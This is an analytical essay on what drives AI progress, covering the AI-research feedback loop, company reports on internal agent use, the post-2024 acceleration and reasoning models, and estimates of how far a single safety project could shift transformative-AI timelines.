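Ideas get harder to find in both rows. Progress still accelerates in the second because each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, while the number of AI researchers doubles. If each doubling took exactly twice as much work, which corresponds to an r of 1, the pace would stay constant. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. Based on the interval for image recognition, it could take anywhere from a third less time to 19 per cent more.

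Even if software progress eventually slows, it could be very rapid at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software takes one month to double when AI first does all the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. If r is 3, progress speeds up instead, and the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

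### The core feedback loop

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which partial help would be enough to keep progress accelerating. The core feedback loop, in which more capable AI helps to find better algorithms, sustains an acceleration by itself if:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, which is equivalent to the 15 points per tenfold increase given earlier. If the return to research is 1, each ECI point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.

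Suppose researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by 10 per cent. With β at 1, continuing to improve it at the same percentage rate takes 10 per cent more effort. The better algorithms also raise the ECI by about 0.6 points. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, the extra help from AI provides the 10 per cent required. If each point adds less, progress slows unless the company adds more people or chips.

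To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At the time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential METR study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

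That figure is probably too high as an average. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR survey of technical workers in 2026 found self-reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x, which would be 2 to 4 per cent a point. People's work is also only part of research effort. If that part is a third, making every researcher four times as productive raises the total by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent a point.

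But the recent gain may be larger than the average. Suppose AI had made engineers 1.3 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all sixteen. The gain over the last six would then be about 20 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to keep rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

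The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 3x, and research effort still grows 3x, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. So the conclusion that progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, one of the most uncertain numbers in the subject. But the engineers probably exaggerated in their reports, which makes the conclusion more likely to hold.

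Even below the threshold, the loop makes other inputs more effective. At 9 per cent a point and a return of 1, the loop's strength is about 0.59. A permanent 1 per cent increase in research effort from other sources would then eventually improve algorithms by 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without the loop.

### What AI companies report about their own research

AI use inside the leading companies has grown very quickly. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents and other internal coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means it was at most 1 per cent at the start of the year. Epoch AI similarly finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

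OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices it charges customers. That is more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

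Running time measures how much OpenAI uses its agents, but an agent may spend eight hours on something that an engineer could do in one. It may also do work that wasn't worth a person's time, such as testing fifty minor variations of an idea. Those tests can be useful, but they don't add as much as fifty researchers would.

Anthropic's figures on code have the same weakness. Mint, citing the company's share prospectus, reports that Claude wrote 90 per cent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold increase up to the second quarter. If both figures measure the same thing, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months. The value of the research probably did not rise nearly as much.

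All of these figures come from companies that sell coding agents and have a commercial reason to present them as highly productive. But the companies also know things outsiders don't, so their spending is informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of Anthropic's business plan. Anthropic evidently expects this work to pay off, though it could be wrong about how soon.

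Spending also provides a separate check on the core feedback loop. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the effect of more AI labour on research equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with older estimates in which one more ECI point is worth as much as 15 to 30 per cent more computing power for running the model:

gain in research effort per ECI point = (0.15 to 0.30) × share of research spending on running AI

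If a company spent 10 per cent of its research budget on running AI systems, each ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, it would have to spend at least half of the budget that way. Developers don't publish this share, and the estimate of what an ECI point is worth is based on work from 2023. Still, the calculation suggests that the loop was far below the threshold at the start of 2026, when coding tools used at most 1 per cent of OpenAI's research compute. A few more months of doubling could change that considerably.

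The growth of AI labour also makes the drivers harder to separate, because a company can get more work from agents by adding chips instead of hiring engineers. As agents take over more research, extra compute increases research effort by allowing both more experiments and more agents to design them.

### Where AI help runs out

Agents are better at some parts of research than others. In the developers' own tests, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, AI systems generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with those of its researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

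Independent studies of taste are less consistent. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), in *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?*, found that reviewers rated AI-generated ideas highly compared with human researchers' ideas. However, an idea that looks promising to a reviewer can still fail when tested. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts at autonomous research in which AI systems showed weaknesses in both taste and execution.

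In July 2026, METR measured how quickly an agent runs out of useful ideas by having it try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that a 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour. The agent's first improvements cost less than that, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, and a later model might go further. It fits what Cunningham and a co-author call apple-picking, where agents quickly find the easy improvements and little afterwards.

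AI's uneven ability could make the core feedback loop strong for a while and then weak. Suppose two processes each use half the compute for training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute from 100 to 55, so the whole system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even making it a million times as efficient would leave the whole system just under twice as efficient as it was originally. AI research could then speed up sharply and slow again within a few years, unless AI systems also learned to improve the other process.

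## Which driver changed when progress sped up after 2024?

AI systems have improved faster since about 2024. A driver that kept growing at the same rate can't explain the speed-up, so the date helps narrow down the cause.

### How large was the speed-up?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before (15.5 points a year, up from 8.3), according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set records from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet and chose the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024.

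A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI penalised it for its extra parameters. The bent line still scored better, both on the original records and in 80 to 90 per cent of the datasets that Epoch AI made by resampling them. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, however, running from 1.3x to 3.1x for the size of the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its start.

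Time horizons also grew faster. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The recent doubling time is about four months in later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, which would make progress 1.6 times as fast as the long-run average rather than 2.2 times. Epoch AI fitted two lines to METR's data and found a 40 per cent acceleration starting in October 2024.

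### Could the tasks or the index have produced it?

Searching for a break in a short, noisy series often finds one by chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a 1.95x acceleration with a break in spring 2024, using much the same benchmark data as the ECI. When its researchers ran the same search on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations for further study.

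METR's measure depends on a small number of long tasks. In November 2025 its suite had 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR raised the number to 31 in January 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that the lower figure was about the same as for older models. But the UK AI Security Institute's four-month doubling time is for the 80 per cent horizon, so the faster growth isn't confined to the 50 per cent figure.

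The ECI has a different weakness. A 15-point gain in 2025 may not represent the same improvement as a 15-point gain in 2022. The forum post *General capability* compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. In both cases, the spacing between scores comes from the statistical model. People also design benchmarks in response to existing models. If they write new tests around skills that the latest models are just acquiring, scores on those tests will rise quickly for a while.

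Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more strictly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. On WeirdML, where models must solve unusual machine-learning problems in five attempts without outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

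The three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming. Computers can easily check answers in both fields, and developers have deliberately trained models on them. The evidence for a speed-up in those fields is therefore good, but the evidence for one across all kinds of work is much weaker. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The test measured the models' ability, not their rate of improvement, but it shows that a model can score high on the index and still fall short at everyday work.

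### Which drivers changed at the right time?

| Driver | What happened | Did it change in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Grew 4–5x a year | No |
| Staff at leading developers | Grew 2–3x a year | No |
| Revenue | Grew faster in 2025 and 2026 | No, later |
| AI help with research | Became substantial in 2025 and 2026 | No, later |
| Training methods | First reasoning models appeared | Yes, in September |

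At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute, compute alone could have added the extra 7 points a year only if its annual growth factor had tripled, for example from 4x to 12x. Compute growth in the record-setting models did not speed up that much. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, three times as much as GPT-4 took 29 months earlier. That increase should add 7 or 8 points, but GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, the extra compute would explain only 15 of those points. GPT-4.5 came out about five months before GPT-5 and scored 12 points lower, although it probably took more compute to train.

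More compute could still produce progress on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 24 times the figure for GPT-4. On the same slope, that increase corresponds to a gain of 21 points, which is Grok 4's entire lead over GPT-4. The estimate for Grok 4 is rough, but it suggests that xAI nearly matched OpenAI mainly by using more compute, while OpenAI relied on better methods.

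Revenue growth increased too late to explain why progress sped up after 2024. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth of the leading companies' combined revenue at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Combined growth could rise without either of the two main companies speeding up. OpenAI grew 3–4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

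AI assistance also came too late to explain a change in 2024. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which later models speed them up.

The timing test is least reliable for investment, because money takes time to have an effect. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a data centre takes one or two years to build. Investment that followed ChatGPT could therefore have started to pay for many more experiments around 2024, and some of the research that led to reasoning models may have depended on it. The figures for OpenAI's computing capacity begin at the end of 2023, so they can't show whether it had recently begun to grow faster.

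### How well do reasoning models fit?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training rewards the successful attempts.

In Epoch AI's test, fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions across the three accelerating measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 ECI points a year and other models gain 6. But several smooth curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't establish that progress changed abruptly.

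The estimated break came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, which seems to be a problem for this explanation. The method accounts for part of the gap. On the day o1-preview came out, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for other models, and it rose 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in about February 2024. A method that requires the two lines to meet will therefore place the break in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

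But ordinary models were also improving quickly by then. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the record was still only 126.5, held by Claude 3 Opus. By October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 134.3 without being a reasoning model. That is about 12 points a year, close to the later rate for reasoning models. Better training data could explain it. Or 2023 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is a return to normal. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 121 to 130. If its true score was lower, progress in 2023 was faster than it looks.

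The pattern across tasks is further evidence that reasoning models caused the speedup. More staff or more money should have helped with most tasks, whereas reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check. Progress sped up on tasks with easily checked answers but not on WeirdML. The WeirdML result is weak evidence, because Epoch AI has only a year of scores from before reasoning models.

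A new training method comes from research, so the timing points to research more than to the other drivers. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had reasoning models by the end of February 2025. This suggests that the field would have developed them fairly soon without OpenAI, although these three companies had OpenAI's example to follow.

### New uses for compute

Reasoning models also gave developers two new ways to use compute, on reinforcement learning and on longer reasoning for each answer. Epoch AI notes that both grew at about the time reasoning models appeared, which makes it hard to say how much either contributed. Someone who thinks compute drives progress could argue that OpenAI's discovery mattered because it created these new uses for compute.

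Such a change would hardly show in the growth of total training compute, because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the total. The table shows the effect of increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold at a time while pre-training, the main training run, stays the same size.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total |
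|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute costs very little, but the last is extremely expensive. Epoch AI's working assumption is that OpenAI's o3 used about 10 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and that Grok 4 used between 10 and 100 per cent. Epoch also assumes that Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as Grok 3, which xAI had released only months earlier. These figures rest partly on a slide from xAI's launch presentation, but they suggest that reinforcement learning compute grew far faster than training compute as a whole. It can't do so for long, because once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, it can only grow about as fast as the whole budget.

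DeepSeek's models give a rough idea of how much this compute improved performance. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from V3, an ordinary model it had released less than a month before. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 4.0 × 10²⁴, or 18 per cent more. R1 scores 6.6 points higher on the ECI, a gain that would normally take about 2.8 times the compute. By March 2025, an updated V3 that doesn't reason at length had gained 4 points with about the same estimated compute as the original. Much of the improvement therefore seems possible without longer answers, though DeepSeek may have used what it learned from R1 to train the updated model.

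OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that do more computation for each answer, and comparing them with the standard versions is one way to estimate how much that computation helps. On the ECI, GPT-5 Pro scores only 0.3 points more than GPT-5. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points more than GPT-5.5, or about eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate, but even this difference is uncertain because the two models' intervals overlap. GPT-5.5 Instant, a version made for quick replies, scores 15 points less than GPT-5.5, or about a year of progress. It may also be a smaller or differently trained model, so longer reasoning alone would probably add less than 15 points.

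The supply of compute for running models has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while the raw computing power of AI chips grew 2.6x. The first figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which limit how fast a model can produce text. The estimate covers the period up to late 2026, so this growth can't explain a change in 2024, but it may help explain why the faster pace continued.

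Research still better explains why progress sped up. Developers already had the chips but had no comparably good way to use them to improve reasoning until someone found a training method that worked. However, the gain would have been smaller with far fewer chips, because developers could not have scaled up reinforcement learning so quickly or let millions of users run models that reason for minutes at a time.

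### A further speed-up at Anthropic

AI assistance did not cause the change in 2024, but it may have caused a later one. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings in November 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

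Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI use would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without it, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

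Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration.

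Public scores show some of the same change. Anthropic's best ECI score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Some of the faster rise was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which it trailed by 3 points at the start of the later period and led by the end. Across the field, Epoch AI finds that a steady rise of 14 points a year fits the record scores from September 2024 to June 2026. METR's estimate also includes unreleased models, so the field's records may not yet reflect all the progress METR saw.

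A sudden jump can also happen without AI assistance. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was far above the company's earlier trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about the model, quotes Anthropic's conclusion from staff interviews that people had made the underlying advances without significant help from AI. The post suggests a larger training run as another likely factor. A larger run is compatible with METR's finding on compute, because a company whose compute grows steadily may still use it in a few large steps.

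### Why did forecasters change their dates?

Forecasts of transformative AI changed a lot over the same period, but they are a poor guide to how the drivers changed. The AI Futures forecasters moved theirs in both directions within a year. In December 2025, their forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than it had been in April. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes this mainly to a better model of how AI speeds up research, more than to new evidence. The forecasters now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In April 2026, they moved their dates earlier again, and by then they estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The best ECI scores stayed close to the same straight line throughout those twelve months.

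A forecast can also change because its inputs were wrong from the start. Davidson's earlier model of AI progress predicted human-level AI in 2040. With updated figures for compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Compute had grown and algorithms had improved faster than he assumed, so the forecast could move by about a decade without either speeding up.

New information about old events has a similar effect. According to Mowshowitz, METR's report on Anthropic led many people to shorten their timelines in November 2026, although the acceleration it describes had begun a year earlier. The acceleration surprised people partly because they had thought it unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster,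 someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. These forecasts aren't directly comparable with METR's estimate of about 2x, which is for a single company's test scores.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028, even though AI was improving quickly by every measure described here. The question requires one system to pass several specific tests, including the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. Developers have little reason to build one system that passes them all, so the date can move later while AI becomes more useful.

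A forecaster's median date can slip even when nobody has learned anything about the drivers. Suppose she believes the chance of success is 25 per cent each year, whatever has happened before. Her median date is then always about two years and five months away. If a year passes without success, the date moves a year later, although she still expects the same rate of progress.

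## How far can one safety project move the date?

Most safety researchers don't set out to make AI more capable, but some of their work does so anyway. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in 2023 that people should expect this side effect to be small. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes his argument and disputes it. The disagreement is partly about numbers, so it helps to estimate how much sooner transformative AI could arrive because of a typical project.

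### The argument for a small effect

Christiano points out that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. Each additional person in their area also adds less, because people duplicate each other's efforts.

Safety researchers are a small part of the field, but how small depends on who counts as an AI researcher. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety. That is at most about 0.3 per cent of the world's hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. But if only 6,000 people do the research behind the most capable models, which is a guess, there is one safety researcher for every ten of them. The fraction is probably shrinking. Technical safety researchers have doubled from the roughly 300 that the same author estimated for 2022, but staff at the leading developers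 grew much faster over those three years.

The point about intentions is harder to quantify. Studying whether a model is lying may not help anyone train a better one, but getting models to follow instructions is work on something customers pay for, whatever the researcher's motive. Christiano allows that the details of a particular case can overturn his general expectation, though he thinks most safety researchers who worry about this haven't examined those details realistically. Safety researchers argue about RLHF more than any other case.

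### An illustrative calculation

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 15x a year. In natural logarithms, which make the arithmetic easier, its growth rate is ln 5 + ln 3, or about 2.7 a year. If the project adds to research on algorithms and nothing else, the time it saves is:

time saved = added effort × relevance × elasticity × [ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 5)] × duration

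Relevance is how much the work advances algorithms compared with the same amount of average capabilities research.

Suppose six extra people join the 6,000 for a year, with the usual access to chips, and their safety project is as relevant as average capabilities research. Research effort is 0.1 per cent higher that year. With an elasticity of 0.5, algorithms improve 0.05 per cent faster. Algorithms supply 41 per cent of the growth in effective compute, so overall progress is 0.02 per cent faster. Over a year, that brings transformative AI forward by 1.8 hours. If the project is ten times as relevant, it brings transformative AI forward by about 18 hours.

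The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 5x a year | 4x to 6x | 1.9 to 1.7 hours |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year | 2x to 10x | 1.3 to 2.6 hours |
| Elasticity | 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.9 to 3.6 hours |
| Added effort | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | 11 minutes to 18 hours |
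| Relevance | 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 11 minutes to 18 hours |

The range for training compute is Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval. The other ranges are judgements.

The share of past progress that came from algorithms matters little here. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, one person puts capabilities research at less than 30 per cent of everything that shortens timelines, with the rest coming from things like compute, product experience and growth in human capital. Using 30 per cent instead of 41 reduces the shift in the date from 1.8 hours to 1.3.

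The elasticity of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true figure could be lower. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit on faster progress, even with help from advanced AI. If so, adding six people without more chips speeds up progress less than the calculation assumes.

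A project's relevance matters most because it is a guess. The added effort varies just as widely between projects, but anyone can count the people on a project. The commenter who gave the 30 per cent figure thinks that safety researchers who ignore side effects accelerate capabilities about a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. The commenter has the impression that others in the safety community would say about as much, or even ten times as much for good alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend). These views imply that the six-person project moves the date by 11 minutes, 1.8 hours and 18 hours respectively.

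### Comparing the cost with the benefit

Eighteen hours might be a reasonable price for an important safety result and a bad one for a useless result. The same commenter suggests a simple way to compare the two:

cost as a share of the benefit = A × B × C

A is safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which the commenter puts at 1 to 10 per cent. B is relevance, which the commenter puts at 10 per cent. C is the harm of accelerating capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of accelerating safety research by a month, which the commenter guesses is 10. The harm is then 1 to 10 per cent of the benefit. Because things other than research also shorten timelines, the commenter's final estimate is about 1 per cent.

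If B is 1 instead of 0.1, the harm rises to between 10 and 100 per cent of the benefit, and at the top of that range the project does no net good. If B is 10, the harm at least equals the benefit. The commenter accepts that side effects would then be a major consideration in choosing projects.

C is mostly a judgement about safety, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Some safety researchers think each step in alignment depends on the one before, so extra people can't make up for lost time. If they're right, C is larger. The formula also uses an average benefit for all safety research, so it doesn't help much in assessing a project that will produce either an important result or nothing.

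Avoiding side effects also has a downside. The commenter argues that ruling out 30 per cent of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as shrinking every topic by 30 per cent, because the remaining topics would become crowded.

### Discoveries and rediscovery

The calculation treats a project as a little extra research effort, but some projects produce a discovery that everyone can use. If the discovery permanently multiplies effective compute by some factor, and nobody else would have found it, the time saved is that factor's logarithm divided by 2.7.

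| Lasting gain in effective compute | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 days |
| 5% | 6.6 days |
| 2x | 3 months |
| 10x | 10 months |

So a small team that finds a lasting 1 per cent gain saves about as much time as 18 projects like the one in the calculation. But a gain measured in isolation may be much smaller in practice, as it was for the Transformer changes that the MIT group combined.

The table also assumes that nobody else would have made the discovery. If somebody else would have made it before transformative AI arrives, the direct effect disappears and only follow-on effects remain, such as earlier revenue or earlier research that builds on it.

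Suppose a project finds a method that doubles effective compute a year before anyone else would have. The doubling adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, and better models help with research. If each point adds 3 per cent to research effort, research effort rises by about 14 per cent that year. With an elasticity of 0.5, the extra progress saves about ten days, compared with three months if nobody else would have found the method. If each point adds 9 per cent, the figure suggested by Anthropic engineers' reports, the saving is about a month. These follow-on effects grow as AI does more of the research.

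How soon others would make the same discovery depends on how many people are looking for it. Conjecture argues that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. A discovery that looked obvious to one safety researcher might therefore have taken others years. The quick spread of reasoning models suggests that this argument is weaker now than it was in 2023.

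Discoveries made closer to transformative AI are also less replaceable, even if competition is just as intense. A method that others would find a year later has no direct effect on the date if transformative AI is ten years away, but has its full effect if transformative AI is six months away.

A lead can also fade without anyone repeating the same discovery. In the Jones model, someone who gets ahead has used up some of the easy improvements. If efficiency is 1 per cent higher than it would have been, its growth rate is β per cent lower. With efficiency growing 3x a year and β at 1, two-thirds of the lead disappears within a year, and the original 1.8 hours shrinks to under half a minute after five years. With β at 0.5, about two-fifths disappears within a year, and about seven minutes remain after five. The model assumes that everyone else's research effort grows as it would have anyway.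 If a lead also brings in more money or more help from AI, it fades more slowly.

### Does a small lead compound?

Conjecture objects that even small steps can have large effects if they come early. It argues that progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers exhaust a research direction. A hypothetical graph in its post shows two such curves, one slightly higher than the other, and the higher one reaches the first lethal AI system much sooner. On this view, we have to consider how much a project's contribution will grow, as well as its size today.

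Rohin Shah, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, replied that the "small" increase in the graph isn't small, because it brings the catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the remaining time. It must therefore equal the progress that everybody else would make in the time it cuts. Another commenter added that this is easier to see on a logarithmic plot, where the two curves are parallel lines. If a jump brings the date from 15 years away to 10, it was equal to five years of progress when it happened.

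Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound. It gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which would be worth much more after ten years if it grew by 20 per cent a year.

That is true, but everyone else's investment grows too. Suppose total investment would otherwise have been $100 billion.

| | Without the discovery | With it | Difference | Lead in time |
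|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 billion | $102 billion | $2 billion | 40 days |
| After 10 years | $619 billion | $632 billion | $12.4 billion | 40 days |

Compounding makes the difference in dollars grow sixfold but leaves the lead in time unchanged. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* drew the general lesson that, under exponential growth, a discovery shortens timelines by as long as the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress.

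Another commenter wondered whether Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential. It doesn't, as long as progress depends only on the current level of capability, C:

dC/dt = f(C)

Raising C from C₀ to C₁ puts the world where it would have been a little later. Because only C affects what happens next, the world then follows the same path as before, but ahead by the time it would have taken to get from C₀ to C₁. This lead never changes, whatever positive f we choose, even one that makes C rise to infinity on a definite date.

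If capabilities C grow at the rate f(C) = kC², percentage growth speeds up as C rises. A 1 per cent jump in C ten years before the date brings the date forward by 36 days, while the same jump one year before brings it forward by 3.6 days. Early gains move the date more in this case, as Conjecture suggests, but only because the field takes longer to make 1 per cent of progress early on. The full 36-day shift happens at the time of the jump rather than building up over the following years.

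### When a lead can grow or shrink

AI progress depends on more than one input, and a project may advance one without the others. The six-person project puts algorithms 4.4 hours ahead of schedule but doesn't change compute, so it brings the date forward by only 1.8 hours. If better models then bring in revenue that pays for chips earlier, compute may catch up and the shift may grow towards 4.4 hours.

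The shift in the date can't grow beyond 4.4 hours if the drivers only help one another. No driver is more than 4.4 hours ahead, so the world is no further along than it would otherwise have been 4.4 hours later, and it can't gain more than that afterwards. By the same reasoning, a discovery that puts algorithms a month ahead can bring the date forward by at most a month, however strongly money, chips and research reinforce each other.

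This limit no longer applies when a decision is made on a fixed date. Suppose a company decides once a year whether to build a large data centre. If a good result arrives one day earlier and just makes the deadline, the data centre could be built a year sooner. The chance of that one day tipping the decision is about 1 in 365, so the average effect is still about a day. Thresholds like this make the effect of a small project harder to predict, but not larger on average.

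Races between companies can be a more serious exception. If a modest improvement lets one company overtake another, the company that fell behind may double its spending. If it would have done so a month later anyway, the improvement speeds up progress by at most a month. But if the race would never have started otherwise, the improvement may have changed the pace of the field for years. A race can also slow some things down, for example if companies stop publishing their research.

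In the comments, Conjecture doubts that the field was bound to pursue large general language models. It thinks the direction became fixed when GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scaling, and that researchers might otherwise have worked on symbolic AI or on dividing problems among smaller LSTMs. If small events can change the direction of research, a project could move the date by more than the few hours it would on a fixed path. But very few projects of any kind have changed the field's direction, so this gives no reason to expect an ordinary safety project to do so.

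### Does going slower now mean going faster later?

A capability overhang is an ability that people could get out of existing models or chips but haven't yet. Christiano argues that avoiding work like RLHF creates one. People underestimate AI for longer and progress is slower for a while, but change is faster and more abrupt once they realise their mistake, so some of the time gained by holding back is later lost.

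A comment defending this argument, apparently by Christiano himself, puts numbers on it. If AI looks as good today as it would otherwise have looked in a year, transformative AI might come half a year sooner. It doesn't come a full year sooner because investment, chips, training for new researchers and product development all take time. The world loses a year at today's level of capability but gains half a year at higher levels. If a later year is worth twice as much for safety, the two effects cancel out:

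−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0

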